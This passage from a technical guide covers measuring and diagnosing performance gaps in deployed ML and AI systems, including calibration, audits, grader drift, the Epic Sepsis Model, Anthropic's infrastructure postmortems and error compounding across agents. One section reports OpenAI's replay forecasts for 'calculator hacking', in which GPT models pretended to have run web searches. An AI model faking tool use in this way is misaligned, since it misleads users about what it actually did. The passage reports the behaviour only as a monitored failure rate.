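The hospital can estimate the model's sensitivity from the predicted risks before it knows which patients deteriorated. Among 1,000 patients, the model raises 135 alarms, and the average predicted risk of those patients is 29.6%. The other 865 have an average predicted risk of 1.16%. The expected number of patients who deteriorate is therefore 135 × 0.296 ≈ 40 in the first group and 865 × 0.0116 ≈ 10 in the second, which gives an estimated sensitivity of 40 / 50 = 80%.

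The estimate assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% deteriorate. Suppose a new treatment protocol doubles the true risk of the patients without an alarm, without changing their recorded readings. The model now misses 20 patients instead of 10, and its sensitivity is 40 / 60 = 67%. The estimate is still 80% because it uses only the predicted risks, which have not changed.

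The estimate can fail even if the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Suppose a model is 90% confident in its prediction for every patient, but is right for 95% of older patients and 85% of younger ones. With equal numbers of each, it looks calibrated. If younger patients become 80% of the total, accuracy falls to 87% while average confidence stays at 90%. For the estimate to hold, the model has to be calibrated within every group whose share might change, which is a much stronger requirement than being calibrated overall.

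Calibration often deteriorates before other measures do. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study of seven models for predicting acute kidney injury. Over nine years, the models' ability to rank patients by risk stayed about the same, but their predicted risks became less accurate. Kopanitsa's deterioration model showed the same pattern within months. In both cases, performance estimates based on the models' confidence would have become misleading, and only labels could have revealed the problem.

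### Reproducing the shift on labelled data

Another approach is importance weighting, the usual correction for covariate shift. It calculates the model's accuracy on old cases whose labels are known, giving more weight to those that resemble current cases. It fails if the measurements have changed, as in the earlier sepsis example, or if the data pipeline is broken. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that predicts which users of a music streaming service will cancel. When users become less active, more of them will cancel. A fault that replaces their activity figures with zeros produces similar data but doesn't make them more likely to cancel.

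Leest and colleagues simulated both situations and compared three estimates of the model's F1 score. One assumed that nothing had changed, and another used importance weighting. The third, optimal transport, matches each current case to an old one and borrows its label, on the assumption that the recorded inputs have changed but the outcomes have not. The table gives the average error of each estimate in points:

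| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 12 | 1 | 41 |
| Activity figures became zero for half the users | 9 | 16 | 5 |
| Both | 6 | 11 | 36 |

Importance weighting and optimal transport each worked well for one kind of change and badly for the other. When both changes happened together, the method that assumed nothing had changed had the smallest error.

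Their own method reproduces both kinds of change on the old data:

1. Use the pipeline's records to identify each fault, such as a missing age for 60% of users or activity figures that are a week old.
2. Damage the old data in the same way, and fill any gaps as the live system would.
3. Weight the old cases to match the current population, using only variables that the faults have not affected.
4. Run the model on the damaged, weighted data and score it against the known labels.

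They tested this on 12 public datasets and three further prediction tasks, covering subscription cancellations, trip durations and loan defaults. The differences between old and new data were real, but the researchers added the faults. When data were missing, the method's accuracy estimates on the 12 datasets were off by an average of 1.7 points, compared with 2.5 for importance weighting and 3.4 for assuming no change. For subscription cancellations, the three errors were 3.0, 4.9 and 13.5 points. The method usually had the smallest error, but assuming no change was slightly better for the F1 score on loan defaults with missing data (2.9 points against 3.4).

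These tests assumed that the team had correctly identified every fault, which is a favourable setting. The errors grew when the researchers left some faults unidentified. The method has not yet been tested on real incidents in production.

In a 12-week simulation with the cancellation model, the researchers introduced five faults, and labels arrived after 37 days. On average, the method estimated performance better than importance weighting did, but it missed a sharp fall in week 8 that none of the added faults caused. The share of users who cancelled had almost doubled since the previous week, for unknown reasons, and nothing in the monitored data reflected it. Because of the label delay, the team would have learned of the problem in week 13 or 14.

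The simulation also shows that the size of a shift is a poor guide to its importance. In week 6, user profiles failed to load for a substantial share of cases, but fixing this would have barely improved the model's performance.

### Audit samples

Every method that avoids labels depends on an assumption that can only be checked with labels. An audit sample provides them: people carefully label a random sample of production cases, regardless of the system's output. The shop might have experienced staff grade 400 randomly chosen replies each week against the written policy. Complaints and low ratings are no substitute, because customers are happy to get refunds that the policy forbids.

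The hospital has a label for every patient, but it can still audit the labels. If a computer assigns them based on transfers to intensive care, staff can read a random sample of records to see whether this method misses patients who deteriorated but stayed on the ward.

A small audit can be combined with automatic scores for every case, using the prediction-powered inference described under "Setting up a fair comparison". Suppose the shop's grader scores 50,000 replies in a week and passes 94% of them. In the audit of 400, staff reject six replies that the grader passed and accept two that it rejected. The grader was therefore too generous by 4 / 400, or 1 point, and the corrected estimate is 93%. The margin of error depends on how often staff and grader disagree:

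margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the differences / number audited)

Here the variance is about 0.02, so the margin is 1.4 points. With the 400 human labels alone, the margin would have been 2.5 points, and the shop would need about 1,300 human labels to get a 1.4-point margin without the grader.

A worse grader helps much less. If it wrongly passed 24 of the 400 replies and wrongly rejected 8, the estimate would be 90% with a margin of 2.7 points, compared with 2.9 for the human labels alone. The shop should calculate both margins before paying to grade everything.

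In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine this correction with the sequential test that compares L_t with U₀. Each week's corrected estimate replaces the average of the human labels, and the monitor can raise an alarm earlier when the estimate is more precise. A weighting factor, which the software can adjust using earlier weeks' data, controls how much the monitor relies on the grader. The limit on false alarms holds however bad the grader is, as long as each week has some human labels from a representative sample. Methods that use no labels need assumptions about calibration that, as Zhang and colleagues point out, are difficult to validate.

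The shop can also audit some kinds of reply more heavily than others, as long as it weights the results afterwards. Suppose it audits 200 of the 3,000 replies that the grader rejected and 200 of the 47,000 that it passed. Staff find that 184 of the rejected replies and 3 of the passed replies are bad. Scaling each result up to its full group gives an estimate of 2,760 + 705 = 3,465 bad replies, or 6.9% of the total. Without the weighting, the shop would conclude that 47% of its replies were bad.

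Most of the uncertainty in this estimate comes from the three bad replies that the grader passed. A 95% interval for the number of such replies in the whole week runs from about 150 to 2,000. The shop should therefore move most of its audits to replies that the grader passed, even though staff will find fewer mistakes there and may feel they are wasting their time.

Averages can hide a problem in one topic, as they did on the surgical wards. Li simulated a mild drop in quality that affected a single topic and that a cheap grader could not detect. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop, even when a better grader checked 30% of the items. A monitor that kept a separate running score for each topic detected it with the same number of checks.

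### When the grader drifts

If the shop's scores fall, the cause may be the chatbot or the grader, because model providers sometimes change a model without notice.

Li's solution is an anchor set, a fixed collection of old replies with human labels. The current grader scores one of these replies at regular intervals, and a sequential test checks for changes in the difference between its scores and the human labels. A change in the chatbot cannot affect the old replies, so an alarm from the anchor set suggests that the grader has changed. If this alarm comes before the main alarm, or within a set number of items after it, the monitor identifies the grader as the cause.

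Li tested this with two real changes to a grader. The monitor identified a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash as a change in the grader in all 60 runs. With stricter grading instructions, it was right in 110 of 120 runs. It can be wrong when the main alarm comes too early for the anchor set to correct it, so the monitor has to check the anchors often enough to correct the alarm in time.

A team with an anchor set still needs fresh audits. If customers start asking about a new product and the grader misjudges the chatbot's replies, the anchor set will not reveal the errors because it contains no questions about that product. When the chatbot and the grader change at about the same time, the monitor will attribute the whole change to the grader, so the team needs newly labelled replies to measure the chatbot.

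### What teams do in practice

Monitoring practice lags well behind these methods. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report also known as AI 800-4, drew on 87 papers and three workshops attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies. It divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Comparing test and production results falls under functionality, where the obstacles include missing labels, the difficulty of detecting drift, and the lack of established baselines and thresholds for action.

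One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." The report also identifies a shortage of research on feedback loops between people and AI systems. It aims to document problems and does not recommend particular tests or thresholds. An organisation that follows NIST's advice to compare test and production results must therefore design the monitoring itself.

There is also little evidence about which monitoring tools work. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 sources, including academic papers, company blogs and vendors' websites. Of these, 78 presented a monitoring approach or tool:

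| Evidence that the approach works | Sources |
|---|---|
| Claims without a formal evaluation | 45 |
| Offline or controlled evaluation | 24 |
| Evaluation in live production | 9 |

Most of the unevaluated claims came from tool vendors' websites, which rarely include formal evaluations, so the table partly reflects the choice of sources. Even so, nine live evaluations is very few for software sold so widely. Only two of the 94 sources described monitoring concept drift directly, while input drift was among the most commonly monitored properties. Teams that track accuracy against real labels would still notice concept drift indirectly, but a team that relies on input statistics would miss it, as the shop did in January.

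Tools for testing models before release are rarely designed for continued monitoring. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 57 evaluation harnesses, which are programs that run a model on test cases and score the results. Only 8.8% of them could raise an alert when a score fell between runs, and 7.0% could sample production traffic. Just 22.8% reported any uncertainty around their scores, so users of the others cannot tell from the output whether a small fall is real. A team may use separate software for these tasks, but it then has to make sure that both programs define the metric the same way.

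Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for surveillance after release. Some hospitals may monitor these tools themselves, but without a plan from the developer, each hospital has to choose its own baseline, and results from different hospitals will be hard to compare.

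## Finding the cause of a gap

Monitoring can show that a gap exists, but the remedy depends on the cause. A team should first check that the gap is larger than sampling error and that the test and production figures use the same metric, unit and threshold. To find the cause, it can then start from the test setup, swap in one production condition at a time, and measure the score after each swap.

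### The swaps

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Run the old test set through the production system | Differences between the system that the team tested and the one in use |
| Run recorded production inputs through the test environment | The same differences, measured on the cases that users bring |
| Reweight the test set to the production mix | The effect of the input mix |
| Relabel a sample blind | Changes in the graders or in the definition of a correct answer |
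| Split production results by version, date and subgroup | When the loss began and whom it affects |

Splitting the existing results takes the least work, so it is a sensible first step. When they are split by date, a score that drops on the day of a software release suggests that the system caused the gap, while a slow decline is more typical of a changing input mix. Dates can be misleading, though, because several things may change in the same week.

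When the shop runs its old test set through the production system, the questions should take the same route as customers' messages, with the same servers, prompt and time limits. Only the payment tool should be simulated.

Drift statistics can suggest which inputs to reweight, but reweighting only works for inputs that the test set contains. If the shop has started selling gift cards and no test question mentions them, reweighting can't account for them.

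For blind relabelling, the team shuffles test and production replies together and has the same people grade them all without knowing where each came from.

### A worked example

Suppose the shop's chatbot answered 92% of questions correctly in the test and answers 84% correctly in production. All the questions concern deliveries or refunds. The shop makes the swaps one after another and keeps each change in place:

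| Step | Deliveries correct | Refunds correct | Share about refunds | Overall | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 95% | 83% | 25% | 92% | |
| Use the production system | 95% | 75% | 25% | 90% | 2 points |
| Reweight to the production mix | 95% | 75% | 40% | 87% | 3 points |
| Grade by the production standard | 95% | 72.5% | 40% | 86% | 1 point |
| Actual production result | 95% | 67.5% | 40% | 84% | 2 points |

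The first loss occurs because the production system has a shorter time limit for policy searches, so the chatbot sometimes answers refund questions without finding the policy. The score drops another 3 points because production has a larger share of refund questions, which are harder. It drops 1 more point because production graders reject replies that leave out the return address, while the test graders accepted them.

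The swaps leave the last 2 points of the gap unexplained. The likely cause is that some questions now have different correct answers, since the shop has cut its refund period from 30 days to 14. But the remainder also includes the effect of anything the swaps missed, such as harder questions within each topic. The shop can check by regrading a sample of production replies against the old 30-day policy. If accuracy rises by about 2 points, the policy change explains the remainder.

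These steps need fairly large samples, but smaller samples are enough if both systems answer the same questions. Suppose both answer 1,000 test questions, and the production system gets 30 wrong that the test system got right and 10 right that the test system got wrong. The loss is 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points. If each system answered a separate sample of 1,000 questions, the margin would be about 2.5 points, and the shop couldn't tell whether the system had caused any loss.

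### Why the order changes the shares

If the shop reweights the test set before it switches to the production system, accuracy falls from 92% to 90.2%, and then to 87%. The input mix now accounts for 1.8 points of the drop instead of 3, and the system accounts for 3.2 instead of 2. The total is 5 points either way, but the system is now the larger cause.

This happens because the two causes interact. The short time limit lowers accuracy on refund questions by 8 points, and the share of those questions rises by 15 percentage points. The product of the two, 1.2 points, is lost only when both changes are present, and the calculation assigns it to whichever change comes second. A team can instead average the results over all orders, which is called the Shapley value. This gives 2.6 points for the system and 2.4 for the mix. With four causes there are 24 orders, and the extra work is rarely worthwhile.

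To decide what to repair, it is more useful to know how much production accuracy would improve if the shop fixed only one cause. The shop can estimate this for the system by running production inputs through the test environment. Accuracy would rise from 84% to 87.2%, so restoring the longer time limit would add 3.2 points, assuming the losses from grading and the new policy stay the same.

Raman and colleagues made similar swaps with real data from the medical trial in which accuracy at identifying conditions fell from 95% to 34%. Replacing the doctors' complete case descriptions with single messages written by patients lowered accuracy to 83%, and allowing a conversation of several turns lowered it further to 64%. They attribute the remaining 30 points to people having to reach their own conclusions after the conversation. They warn that each cause's share of the gap depends on the order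 of the swaps, and suggest treating a cause as important if its share is large in several orders. Better test questions could have revealed about half of the gap, but only a study with real users could have revealed the rest.

### Why OpenAI's replay forecasts missed

Williams and colleagues used two swaps to explain the errors in their replay forecasts for GPT-5.4. The forecasts used conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.2. After the release, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own production conversations. For each kind of misbehaviour, they could then split the error into two factors:

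forecast / production rate = (forecast / same-model replay) × (same-model replay / production rate)

In the first factor, the model and the replay environment are the same and only the source of the conversations differs, so it measures input error. In the second, the model and the source of the conversations are the same, so a difference must come from the replay environment or from chance. The two errors can cancel out. For example, if older conversations double the rate of a behaviour and the environment halves it, the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

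The largest miss was for calculator hacking, the pretended web searches first seen in GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2 did this in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies. Replay forecast a fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate rose to 35.2. Most of this 21-fold error came from the environment. Williams and colleagues estimate that, with a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 here.

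They suspect that the main problem was generating the replayed answers with different software than production used. They have since corrected this mismatch, but they have not shown that it caused the calculator-hacking miss in particular. The result is still encouraging for replay, because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict how users will change.

OpenAI could make this comparison only after it had released GPT-5.4 and had production conversations with it. But a team can run the same check on its current model at any time. If the shop replays its current chatbot's conversations with that same chatbot and the failure rates differ from those in production, it should fix the replay environment before using it to forecast the next version.

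### Finding the subgroups that lose most

In the worked example, accuracy fell by 15.5 points on refund questions but not on deliveries. The shop could find this by splitting its results by topic, but in other systems the affected group may be a combination of characteristics that nobody thought to check. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called SHIFT that searches for such groups and then for the variables responsible.

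The method starts from a standard formula for splitting a gap in two. Write Z_test(x) for the average loss on input x under test conditions, and Z_prod(x) for the same in production. Then

gap = [average of Z_test over production inputs − average of Z_test over test inputs] + average of (Z_prod − Z_test) over production inputs

The part in square brackets is the effect of the input mix, and the rest is the effect of a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. The formula assumes that the system stays the same. It would assign 3 points to each part if applied to the shop's production system, because it cannot separate the effect of a stricter grader from that of a changed refund policy. Separating them still requires blind relabelling.

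SHIFT applies the formula within subgroups, in two stages:

1. **Where is the loss?** The team chooses the smallest subgroup and the smallest loss it cares about, such as 5% of cases and 5 points. One test asks whether any subgroup of at least that size has lost more than that because of the input mix. Another asks the same about a changed relation.
2. **Which variables explain it?** If either test finds such a subgroup, the method tries each variable, or set of variables, in turn. It tests whether a shift in those variables alone would account for the loss in every subgroup, to within the chosen tolerance.

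A search for the worst subgroup will almost always find one that looks bad by chance. SHIFT therefore uses part of the data to find a candidate subgroup and the rest to test it.

The second stage flags a variable when the data fail to rule it out as an explanation. A small sample rules out very little, so a flagged variable is only a lead to investigate. The first stage can miss real problems. In simulations with 8,000 cases from each setting, it detected a changed relation in one subgroup in 56% of runs, compared with 26% and 6% for two standard tests for distribution shift.

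Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital unexpectedly. The model's accuracy fell by 6.1 points when they moved it from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves many patients with low incomes or no insurance. In one subgroup, containing 42% of the new hospital's patients, the input shift lowered accuracy by 15.4 points. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency department visits most strongly for both kinds of shift.

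When the same variable appears under both headings, its definition may have changed. For example, if one hospital counted visits over a year and the other over five years, the second would record higher numbers, and a count of three would imply a lower risk there. The researchers checked the data extraction and found that the two hospitals had extracted the variable differently. They corrected this, which was a much more direct fix than retraining the model, and the test no longer showed a significant loss from the input mix.

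In another case, a model trained on census data from Nebraska to predict who has public health insurance lost 13.7 points of accuracy in Louisiana. SHIFT found a subgroup, about half of the Louisiana data, where accuracy fell by 19.4 points, and it flagged demographic variables. Updating the model only for the affected subgroup and variables raised its AUROC from 0.69 to 0.75, compared with 0.73 for retraining on everyone. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is only weak evidence that the targeted update was better.

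### Infrastructure faults at Anthropic

Sometimes the whole cause lies in the system around the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three overlapping faults that made some of its Claude models' answers worse:

| Fault | Began | Effect | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The routing software sent some short requests to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | Worse answers | 4 September |
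| A wrong setting on one type of server | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| A compiler bug in the step that chooses the next word | 25–26 August | The most probable word sometimes dropped out of consideration | 4 and 12 September |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made the fault more common. In the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16% of requests to the model. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated problems while others had none. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message to the company's coding agent misrouted.

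Suppose a misrouted request was 10 percentage points less likely to get a good answer. Overall quality would have fallen by 0.08 points at first and by 1.6 points at the worst hour. But comparing results by server type would have shown the full 10-point difference, and about 200 graded answers from each type would usually have been enough to detect it.

Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and still completes the task. The company released changes to small groups first, but acknowledges that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints rose on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with the traffic change made that day.

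The compiler bug shows a limit of the swap method, which assumes that a fault will still appear when engineers try to reproduce it. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on. An earlier workaround had also hidden the bug until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

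Afterwards, Anthropic developed evaluations that could better distinguish working from broken versions of its software, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. This effectively makes the first swap permanent, which seems the right response to faults that exist only in production.

The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 had a similar origin. Anthropic found that direct access to its models through the API was unaffected, which pointed to the product built around them. It eventually identified three changes:

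- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays.
- On 26 March, it released an update meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour's break. A bug made it delete reasoning on every later turn, so the agent seemed forgetful.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which reduced the quality of the code.

At first, neither the company's evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems. Two unrelated changes hid the deletion bug in most sessions, and finding and confirming its cause took over a week. The instruction about length had passed several weeks of testing. Staff found its effect by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. A single drop of that size among many evaluations could be due to chance, but removing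 the instruction was easy, so the company was right not to wait for stronger evidence.

By then, several users had said they were cancelling their subscriptions, as Fortune (2026) reported. In both episodes, users noticed the decline before the evaluations detected it. Sorting complaints by date, version and platform can therefore show where to look for the cause.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-known case of a gap with several causes. Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released it in 2018 to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues published an external validation in JAMA Internal Medicine. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. The model had an AUROC of 0.63 at a large academic centre, missed two-thirds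 of patients with sepsis, and raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUROCs elsewhere ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests three reasons why Epic's own results differed from the external ones. The model used antibiotics as an input, although doctors often prescribe them because they already suspect sepsis. The labels were not based on clinical criteria, and the model did not transfer well between hospitals.

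Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems, with the old version running silently on the same patients. This isolates the effect of the model, since the patients and the labels are identical:

| Range across four health systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
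| AUROC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of alarms that are correct, at 60% sensitivity | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version was better at every site, with results close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported from its own tests, but most of its alarms are still false. The score threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across sites, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get a very different sensitivity.

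The figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. At the University of Michigan, this excluded 30% of sepsis cases. Catching 60% of the remaining cases therefore means catching only about 42% of all sepsis cases.

By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first.

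Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, show how much the label matters. They ran the second version silently on 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern US, and scored the same predictions under three official definitions of sepsis:

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC |
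|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

Changing only the label moved the AUROC by 9 points, almost as much as the difference between the best and worst sites in the four-system study.

The patient mix matters just as much. Under Sepsis-3, the model's AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department, who made up about three-quarters of the sepsis cases. The overall figure is higher because 68% of visits were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted, most of whom were easy to rank as low-risk, like the outpatients in the surgery study. A hospital that plans to use the model only for patients admitted through its emergency department should compare its production results with 0.75.

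## Measuring how errors spread through a system

After finding a faulty component, a team still needs to know how far its errors spread. An outdated policy page can cost the shop money unless a later step corrects for it.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of success is pⁿ. With 100 steps and 99% success per step, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If a check after each step catches and repairs 80% of errors, the failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of success rises to 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 82%.

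Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the same formula for the number of steps a system can complete with a success rate of s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

At a 50% success rate, this gives 69 steps without the check and 346 with it. A test of single steps would show an improvement of only 0.8 percentage points, but the system could handle tasks five times as long.

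The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, that errors are independent, and that no later step corrects an error. These assumptions rarely hold, so real systems can do better or worse than the formula predicts.

### Recovery and shared causes

Later steps sometimes repair earlier errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three language models, in which each model saw the earlier answers to a factual question and wrote a new answer. In the three-model chains, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.42 to 0.27. Of the changes to individual claims from one model to the next, 55% were corrections or improvements, 7% made an error worse, and 15% were deletions or needless changes to correct claims. Factual accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.9%.

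This is weaker evidence of recovery than it seems. The published averages are consistent with GPT-5.3 always answering first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. If so, the score may have fallen partly because the later models make fewer unsupported claims anyway.

A system is more likely to recover from an error when a step has new information. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, cites a finding that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback, and can make it worse. A check that compares a refund with the shop's order records is therefore more likely to catch 80% of errors than a prompt asking the chatbot to look again.

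When failures share a cause, a chain can be more reliable than the formula predicts. Suppose 10% of tasks involve a damaged file that makes each step fail 10% of the time, and no step fails in the other tasks. The average failure rate per step is still 1%, but about 90% of 100-step tasks succeed instead of 37%.

Checks are less useful when errors have shared causes. If three models each have an independent 10% chance of error, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time, compared with 10% if they all make the same mistakes. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of large models agreed almost completely and rarely corrected errors, while small models stayed more independent.

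### Compounding errors in imitation learning

One error can also make later errors more likely. The classic analysis comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's actions from recorded examples. Suppose the system chooses a different action from the expert's with probability ε in the situations that the expert encounters, and a task has H steps. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the extra cost of using the system can grow with the square of the task length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as

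extra cost ≲ min(H, ε × H²)

where each step can cost at most 1.

The square arises because a mistake can take the system into a situation that the expert never encountered. A self-driving car trained on good driving has no examples of how to return from the edge of the road. In the worst case, it makes a mistake at every remaining step. The chance that the first mistake comes at any given step is about ε, so the expected number of mistakes is roughly

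ε × [H + (H − 1) + … + 1] = ε × H × (H + 1) / 2

If a system has a 0.1% chance of making a first mistake at each step, and that mistake makes every later step wrong too, it will make about 5 mistakes on average over 100 steps. It would average 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step. Doubling the task to 200 steps nearly quadruples the number of mistakes, from about 5 to about 19.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger:

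1. Train the system on the expert's examples.
2. Let the system act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain, and repeat.

When a system learns to recover from its own mistakes, the expected number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the task length H instead of H², but only if recovery is possible. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) gives a bound proportional to μ × H, where μ is an upper limit on the loss from a single mistake when the expert takes over afterwards. If a mistake is irreversible, μ can be as large as H, which makes the bound proportional to H² again. Consistent with this, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* finds that consulting the expert in this way brings no improvement in the worst case. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding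 Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) studies another way to avoid quadratic growth, for learners that know how their actions change the environment.

The shop may face the same problem if it trains its chatbot only on transcripts from its best staff. Few of those transcripts show how to respond after an earlier reply has promised a forbidden refund. Staff could add the missing examples by taking real conversations where the chatbot went wrong and writing the correct next reply.

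### Language models that see their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether language models make more errors after they have already made some. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. At every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure comes from carrying out the steps.

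Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best in the main experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, contrary to the assumption of constant reliability.

The drop in accuracy could have been caused by the conversation getting longer or by the mistakes building up in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The length was the same each time, so any difference in accuracy came from the errors.

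Both explanations were partly right. With a correct history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. But accuracy fell for both groups as the researchers added errors to the history. Asking the models to check their answers did not fully solve this problem, but removing the earlier turns reduced it.

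Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. The result is encouraging for current reasoning models, but in real tasks a model often has to rely on its earlier work, so a team should still test its own system.

Later studies refine these findings:

- *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) also altered models' earlier answers. Adding errors hurt later accuracy more than correcting errors helped it, and longer answers caused a separate decline.
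- *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) inserted blocks of text into a task in which the model had to update a counter. The text disrupted the counter far more than it disrupted the work within each step.
- *LEAD* (2026) found that separating a task into isolated steps did more for reliability than merely shortening the context.
- *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a model that carried an exact result through 196 dependent tool calls, using repeated answers to make each basic operation reliable. At 99% per call, the chance of success would have been only 14%.

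A long chain of steps can succeed if each step is reliable enough, but a team cannot work out the success rate of a long task by testing only its first step.

### How the arrangement of agents matters

Errors can also pass between agents in a team. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team. They tested 260 configurations with matched computing budgets, using models from three companies and six sets of tasks, including financial analysis and software repair.

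| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Failures relative to one agent | Reported error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents, with their answers joined unchecked | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate with each other | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Agents under a coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator plus direct contact between agents | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

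The third column follows from the second. The last column is Kim and colleagues' estimate, based on the text that the agents produced, of the extra work caused by failures of coordination. It does not mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often as a single agent. The single agent failed 53% of the tasks, so no team could fail even twice as often. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives a similar limit: if n agents work on separate parts of a task and make independent errors, the task can fail at most n times as often as one agent's part.

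The amplification figure also did not help predict performance once the researchers had accounted for other features of the teams (p = 0.66). They used one value per arrangement for all six sets of tasks, so the data could hardly separate the figure's effect from the effects of everything else that differs between arrangements. The table suggests that joining unchecked answers is a bad idea, but the completion rates are better evidence for this than the amplification figure of 17.2.

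The best arrangement depended on the task. In financial analysis, where agents can research different questions in parallel, a coordinated team raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. In a Minecraft planning task, where each step depends on the last, a coordinated team lowered the rate from 57% to 28%.

*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) attributes the poor results of large teams to agents having to read too much of each other's output. In its system, agents share a store of messages and don't have to wait for each other. When the researchers added an agent that failed at every step, the others carried on without it. But that agent produced only error messages, which are much easier to ignore than a plausible wrong answer.

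In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran three Qwen models in six team arrangements on questions that require facts from several documents, then repeated the runs with plausible false information added. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points, depending on the model, when all the agents that read the shared input received the error, but by only about 2 to 4 points when a single agent received it. The shop's policy database is a shared input of this kind, so it deserves stricter checks than any single agent's notes.

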